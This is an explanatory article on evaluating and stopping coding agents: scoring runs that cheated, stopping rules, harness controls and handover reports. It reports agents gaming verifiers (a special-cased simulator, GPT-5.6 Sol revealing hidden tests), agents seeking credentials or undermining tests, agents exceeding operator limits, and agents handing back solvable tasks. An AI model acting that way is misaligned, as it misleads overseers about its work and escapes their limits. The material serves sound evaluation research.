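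One of the two false passes was a large-scale version of special-casing. The task was to write a fluid flow simulator, which normally divides the space into a grid and calculates the flow at each point. One 134-line submission had no grid and used exact solutions printed in the specification. It also always reported zero for an error measure that the verifier should have calculated itself. When the researchers renamed one output field, this program got full marks. They withdrew an earlier claim that the task tested whether agents could write a real simulator.

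The other false pass came from a 90% threshold. With 13 circuit designs, 12 correct ones were enough for full marks, even if the verifier had proved the thirteenth wrong. A percentage threshold makes sense for small numerical differences, but not when a single failure proves an error.

Liu and colleagues suggest solving each test case by the method the specification prescribes, to see whether that method can reach the required score. When they did this, they found four limits that the prescribed methods couldn't meet. They also looked for cases in which several models gave the same "wrong" answer. In one case, three models produced identical currency figures that contradicted the reference, which used a conversion factor missing from the specification. Such agreement is only a reason to investigate, since models can make the same mistake.

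Tests borrowed from an existing project need the same scrutiny, since developers often write them, as OpenAI points out, to confirm one particular change.

### Scoring a run that cheated

Once a check has found a shortcut, an evaluator still has to decide how to score the run. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

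| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating runs also removed all the data for several long tasks, which helps explain why the interval is so wide.

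The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails two honestly and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator leaves those runs out. The 50% is based on only four tasks, and it holds for all ten only if the model would have done equally well on the six it cheated on, which may have been the hardest.

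Cheating should count as failure when a user wants to know how much usable work an agent delivers. The shortcut rate should also appear beside the score, because a disguised failure can do more harm than one the agent admits. Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Giving the results under all three scoring rules, as METR did, at least shows how much the score depends on the choice of rule.

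None of the rules can correct for cheating that nobody detected, because those runs count as successes under all three. A better measurement would close the loophole and run the task again, as Cursor did when it blocked agents from looking up published fixes. (METR published under an agreement that gave OpenAI a right of review, but it reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

### What to report after a long run

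"All tests pass" leaves out most of what a reader needs in order to judge a long run. A short report on the leap-year function might look like this, with invented figures:

```
Attempts:          9 (6 failed tests, 2 timed out, 1 accepted)
Tokens:            14.2M in total, 1.1M in the accepted attempt
Changes to tests:  none, compared with the original files
Visible tests:     5 of 5 passed
Held-out tests:    1 of 2 passed (2100 is wrong), run once
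Not checked:       years before 1900
```

The number of attempts matters because a late pass may be less trustworthy than an early one. The token count should cover every attempt, including discarded ones. Otherwise, this run would appear to have used less than a tenth of the tokens it did. If the agent changed a test, the report should show the old and new versions and the reason for the change, since the old test may have been out of date.

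Anyone reporting held-out results should note how often they have been used, since they become less reliable once a loop uses them to select code. Sion and April also recommend listing each requirement with the evidence that the code meets it and what remains unchecked. They advise against a single trust score because nobody yet knows how to combine such different kinds of evidence.

The harness should take these figures from its own logs, not from the agent's closing message, which may contain fabricated evidence of success.

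## When to stop an agent and hand the task back

After a failed attempt, an agent can try again or leave the task to a person. Another attempt is worth making as long as:

```
pV - qL > c
```

Given the failures so far, *p* is the chance that the next attempt is correct and *q* is the chance that it is an undetected false pass. *V* is the value of a correct solution, *L* the loss from accepting a wrong one, and *c* the cost of the attempt. *V* depends on what happens if the agent stops. If a developer would then fix the bug for $60, a correct solution from the agent saves about $60, even if leaving the bug unfixed would cost far more.

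### What one more attempt is worth

Half the tasks in the earlier mix are easy (*p* = 50%, *q* = 1%) and half are hard (*p* = 1%, *q* = 2%). Suppose a correct solution is worth $100, a false pass costs $200 and each attempt costs $2.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | *p* | *q* | *pV* − *qL* | After the $2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25.5% | 1.5% | $22.50 | $20.50 |
| 2 | 34% | 17.4% | 1.7% | $14.12 | $12.12 |
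| 3 | 20% | 11.0% | 1.8% | $7.37 | $5.37 |
| 4 | 11% | 6.6% | 1.9% | $2.82 | $0.82 |
| 5 | 6% | 4.0% | 1.9% | $0.12 | −$1.88 |

The fourth attempt is worth about $0.80 and the fifth loses about $1.90, so the loop should stop after four attempts. If a developer could do the job for $60, the loop should stop after three.

Cheaper computation hardly changes when to stop. Even if attempts were free, the sixth would lose about $1.40, because hard tasks produce two wrong solutions for every correct one. A better check justifies more attempts. If a stricter test suite caught three-quarters of the false passes and rejected no correct code, the fifth attempt would gain about $1, and the loop should stop after five. With a perfect check, it should stop after six. If attempts also cost less than $1 each, the loop would never need to stop, because every attempt would be worth its cost even on a task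 known to be hard.

A person could do the stricter check. Only about 6% of fifth attempts pass, so a $10 review of each pass adds an average of about 60 cents per fifth attempt, and the attempt is still worth making.

Nobody knows *p* and *q* for a new task, but a team can estimate them from its records by counting how often first, second and later attempts pass and having someone read a sample of the passes. The estimates should change when the agent learns something new. If the fourth failure reveals the real cause of a bug, a fifth attempt may have a better chance of passing than the table's estimate.

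### Limits on attempts, tokens and time

The simplest stopping rule is a cap on attempts, tokens or time. It works even when nobody can tell that the agent is stuck, which is useful because the monitor that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested detected few of the runs that were past recovery. A cap on attempts alone doesn't control the cost, because one attempt can include hundreds of calls. A token limit controls spending, and a time limit also stops commands that hang.

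Retry limits can multiply when one loop runs inside another. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes a harness in which the code that contacts the model tries three times in each of six rounds, so one failure can lead to 18 requests. An outer loop that restarts the agent ten times could turn those into 180. A single limit on total time and attempts, shared by all the loops, prevents this. That harness never retries a rejected password or a malformed request, since waiting won't fix either.

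Claude Code offers several controls, according to Anthropic's *Best practices* and Anthropic's *CLI reference*, as they stood in August and September 2026:

| Rule | What Claude Code offers |
|---|---|
| Cap on turns | `--max-turns`, for non-interactive runs only, with no limit by default |
| Cap on spending | `--max-budget-usd`, for non-interactive runs only, which also counts helper agents |
| End to a stalled run | `/goal` eventually stops, leaving the goal unmet |
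| End to repeated failed checks | After a stop hook blocks the end of a turn eight times in a row, the harness ends it anyway |
| Fresh start | `/clear` empties the conversation, and `/rewind` returns to an earlier point |
| Report that a task can't be done | The model that judges a `/goal` can return "impossible" |
| Review by a person | Plan mode waits for approval before the agent edits anything |

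In Codex, as described earlier, a `/goal` can have a token budget.

Users may not realize that a scripted run of Claude Code has no turn limit unless they set one. Also, when the harness overrides a stop hook, the turn ends even though the check is still failing, so a script that treats the end of the turn as success would accept broken code.

Human review works best at a few set points. Anthropic warns that a user who has to approve every action stops reading the requests carefully by about the tenth. One good point is just after the agent makes its plan, since many failed runs go wrong within the first few steps. Others are when a run reaches its cap and before the code goes into the main project. At the cap, the reviewer should have a decision to make, such as whether the agent has found a new lead that justifies a larger budget.

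### When an agent repeats itself

Stopping an agent at its first repeated error can end runs that would have succeeded. *TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 runs by Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench tasks. Ending each run at its first repeated failure would have stopped nine of the ten unsuccessful runs, but also 36 of the 50 successful ones.

Their guard therefore tells the agent to change its approach before it ends the run. For each code repository, the guard sets a turn budget of 1.25 times the 90th-percentile length of earlier successful runs. After every tool call, fixed rules check for repeated failures, many errors or a run over budget. If they find any of these, a model reads a summary of the last 24 actions and judges whether the agent is stuck.

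The first time the judge is confident that the agent is stuck, the guard describes the loop to the agent and prompts it to try a materially different approach. If the pattern returns and the judge again finds the agent stuck, the guard ends the run. At 2.5 times the budget, the guard can end a run even if the judge hasn't found the agent stuck, but only if the agent has made many edits, produced many errors and repeated its failures.

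In one Sphinx task, Opus 4.8 had edited the same file 11 times without running a test. After the guard interrupted it, Opus ran the tests and finished in 31 turns, compared with 42 without the guard. On an xarray task that the agent failed both with and without the guard, the guard ended the run after 25 turns instead of 32.

Li and colleagues tested the guard alone on 277 tasks, with three runs of each:

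| Model in Claude Code | Change in cost | Solved without the guard | Solved with the guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.1% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −5.4% | 74.0% | 72.6% |

The guard redirected the agent on about 10% of tasks and ended the run on 3% to 4%. The full system cut costs by 18.4% to 30.9% across five combinations of agent and model, but most of the saving came from removing unused tools and giving the agent notes about the repository.

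The 1.4-point drop for Opus 4.8 is about four tasks in 277 and may be due to chance. If it is real, the guard would lose money at the prices in the example above. It would save 11 cents on a $2 attempt, but lowering the chance of a solution worth $100 by 1.4 points would cost $1.40 on average.

Setting the guard's budget also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded. Li and colleagues used the benchmark's grading for this, but a project with only visible tests would count false passes as successes. Runs that pass by taking shortcuts tend to be quick, so including them could shorten the budget and make the guard interrupt legitimate work too soon.

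### Starting again after a wrong diagnosis

A redirected agent still has its failed work in the context window. Anthropic advises users who have corrected Claude twice on the same issue to clear the conversation and write a better prompt that includes what they have learned. It claims this almost always works better than continuing, but gives no measurements. The Qwen3.5-4B results give the claim some support, since the untrained model did better starting from scratch than with its rejected patch in context.

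The new prompt should list the failing tests, how to run them and the explanations that proved wrong. The user also has to restore the files. Claude Code's `/rewind` reverses only the changes the agent made with its editing tools, so changes it made through shell commands remain. Returning to a Git commit is safer but can still leave new files behind.

### Twelve broken environments

Sometimes neither a redirect nor a restart can help, because the agent needs something only a person can provide. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested whether agents recognise this. They took 102 bug-fixing tasks from ten Python projects and introduced twelve conditions, one at a time:

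| Type | Conditions | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting obstacle | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent can't change; missing dependency; sandbox lost early | Check for a way round, then ask for help |
| Obstacle to testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save the fix and say that it is untested |
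| Temporary fault | One failed Git command; two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again |
| Mistaken task | The bug is already gone | Check, then report it |

(The sandbox is the isolated environment in which the agent runs its commands.)

Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, worked on the tasks in 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each. Fixed rules marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to recognise the obstacle. When the obstacle was source code the agent couldn't change, this was the step by which it had been refused an edit and had either seen evidence that another user owned the files or been refused when it tried to change their permissions.

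When the obstacle was lasting, agents reached that step in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of the runs used all 80 steps. The agents could already have finished honestly by submitting their work marked as unverified.

Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task to a person, with an instruction to use it for lasting faults that the agent couldn't fix. Among pairs of runs in which the agent had enough evidence both times, the results were:

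| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls after sufficient evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs cut off by a limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after it | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The researchers counted a request as unsafe if the agent tried to obtain credentials or undermine the project's existing tests. All of these requests came after the agent had enough evidence to ask for help. The drop in unsafe requests is partly due to shorter runs, which left less time for them. In several incidents in 2026, agents also acted outside the limits their operators had set. Chen and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards completing the task.

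The tool's effect depended on the model. Without the tool, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 reached the limit in about nine runs out of ten, and the tool cut those rates by 65 and 73 percentage points. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit but stopped sooner with the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B used the tool in only 19.7% of runs.

As with the similar option in *ImpossibleBench*, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of telling agents that handing over was acceptable. The tool also didn't help when the task was mistaken because the bug was already gone. Agents reported this and left the code unchanged in only about 11% of runs, with or without the tool.

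The researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B a monitor that pointed out the accumulated evidence and supplied a partly completed report. They tested it on 102 SWE-bench Verified tasks with five of the lasting obstacles. After a handover, a script repaired the environment and the agent continued. The monitor raised the share of runs with a handover from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the share of tasks eventually solved from 7.6% to 21.8%. Handing a task back can therefore be the quickest way to finish it. Only half of the handovers with the monitor met the researchers' strictest standard, which required a supported diagnosis and a faithful account of what the agent had tried.

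On tasks with no fault, the agent solved 50.3% without the monitor and 49.0% with it. Chen and colleagues wanted strong evidence that the monitor would lower the solve rate by no more than three percentage points, and these results don't provide it. But the monitor never intervened on those tasks, so the small difference is probably chance.

All the obstacles in these experiments produced errors or other signs that the agent could recognise. A bug that is too difficult for the agent produces no message indicating that, so those tasks still need a cap.

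### Three tries at a temporary fault

In a follow-up with Qwen3-Coder-30B, Chen and colleagues limited each call to three attempts, including the original, with waits of one second and then two seconds between them. The harness automatically repeated only a short list of safe queries. For other calls, such as edits, it only checked whether the sandbox was responding, because repeating an edit that had partly worked could do damage.

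| Condition | Runs with automatic retries | Did the fault clear? | Solved without retries | Solved with retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git fails once | 15 | yes, in all 15 | 53 of 102 | 52 of 102 |
| Sandbox fails twice | 102 | yes, in all 102 | 49 of 102 | 46 of 102 |
| Sandbox lost after an edit | 101 | never | 43 of 101 | 43 of 102 |
| Unreadable tests | 0 | – | 48 of 102 | 52 of 100 |
| Damaged Python installation | 0 | – | 19 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
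| Bug already gone | 0 | – | 86 of 102 | 79 of 101 |

Automatic retries overcame both temporary faults every time, but none of the changes in task success was statistically significant. In all 102 runs without automatic retries, the agent recovered from the temporary sandbox fault by itself, so retries could not improve the recovery rate. When the sandbox was permanently lost, the agent's edits were already final, so retrying could not improve them. The harness never retried anything in the last three rows, so those differences come from ordinary variation between runs.

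The study could also have missed a real effect. For the Git fault, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 13.5 points to a gain of 11.7. The results also don't show that three is the right number of attempts in general, because the researchers designed the temporary faults to clear after one or two failures, whereas a service that is down for ten minutes would still be down after all three attempts.

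### What a handover should contain

Chen and colleagues looked for four things in a handover report: the obstacle, the agent's progress, the help it needs and a sign that work can resume. Suppose the leap-year agent finds that the test for 2024 expects "false". It might write:

```
Obstacle:     the test for 2024 expects false, but by the specification
              2024 is a leap year
Progress:     full calendar rule written and saved; 4 of 5 tests pass;
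              years after 2024 not tested
Help needed:  decide whether the test or the specification is right
Resume when:  one of them has been corrected
```

GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 reports from the main experiment and judged that 74.1% gave the reader enough to act on. Nearly all explained the obstacle and the help needed, but 36% left out part of the agent's progress, such as what it had already fixed or tested. Without that information, the next person may have to repeat the work or read the whole trajectory. A form with separate fields for finished, unfinished and untested work should help prevent these omissions.

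The ratings are only a rough guide. Terra rated 92.1% of its own reports sufficient, a higher share than for any other model's reports. It wasn't told which model had written each report, but its ratings may be biased toward its own writing style. The researchers haven't measured whether people would agree with the ratings.

### The cost of stopping early

In the mix of easy and hard tasks, a loop that stops after one attempt earns an average of $20.50 per task, compared with $32.90 for a limit of four attempts and $23.20 for a limit of ten. Giving up after the first failure is slightly worse than allowing ten attempts, which is far too many. The exact limit matters less, since stopping after three or five attempts earns within 3% of the best result.

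Real agents also give up on tasks they could solve, as some did in SWE-Marathon, and a tool for handing tasks back can make this more common. When the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, agents with the tool handed the task back in ten of 816 runs. Nine of those ten runs used GPT-5.6 Terra and one used another model, and none submitted anything. In 14 similar runs, the same two models kept going and produced a patch, and eight of those patches passed the held-out target tests, so some of the ten abandoned tasks were probably solvable.

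Ten is a small number of cases, and across all the models the tool made no clear difference to the share of tasks solved when the fault was temporary or absent. But with the tool, Terra's success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. Although the drop wasn't statistically significant, it is large enough that anyone using Terra with such a tool should watch for early handovers.

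A harness could prevent this kind of mistake by accepting a report of a connection failure only after three failed calls in a row. The sandbox in these runs would have recovered by then. The same rule would waste calls on a read-only file system, where one error message is enough to establish the problem, so the number of retries should depend on the type of error.

An unnecessary handover is also easier to correct than a false pass, because a false pass gives nobody a reason to look. After a handover, the person who reads the report can rerun the failed command, see that it now works and send the agent back to the task.
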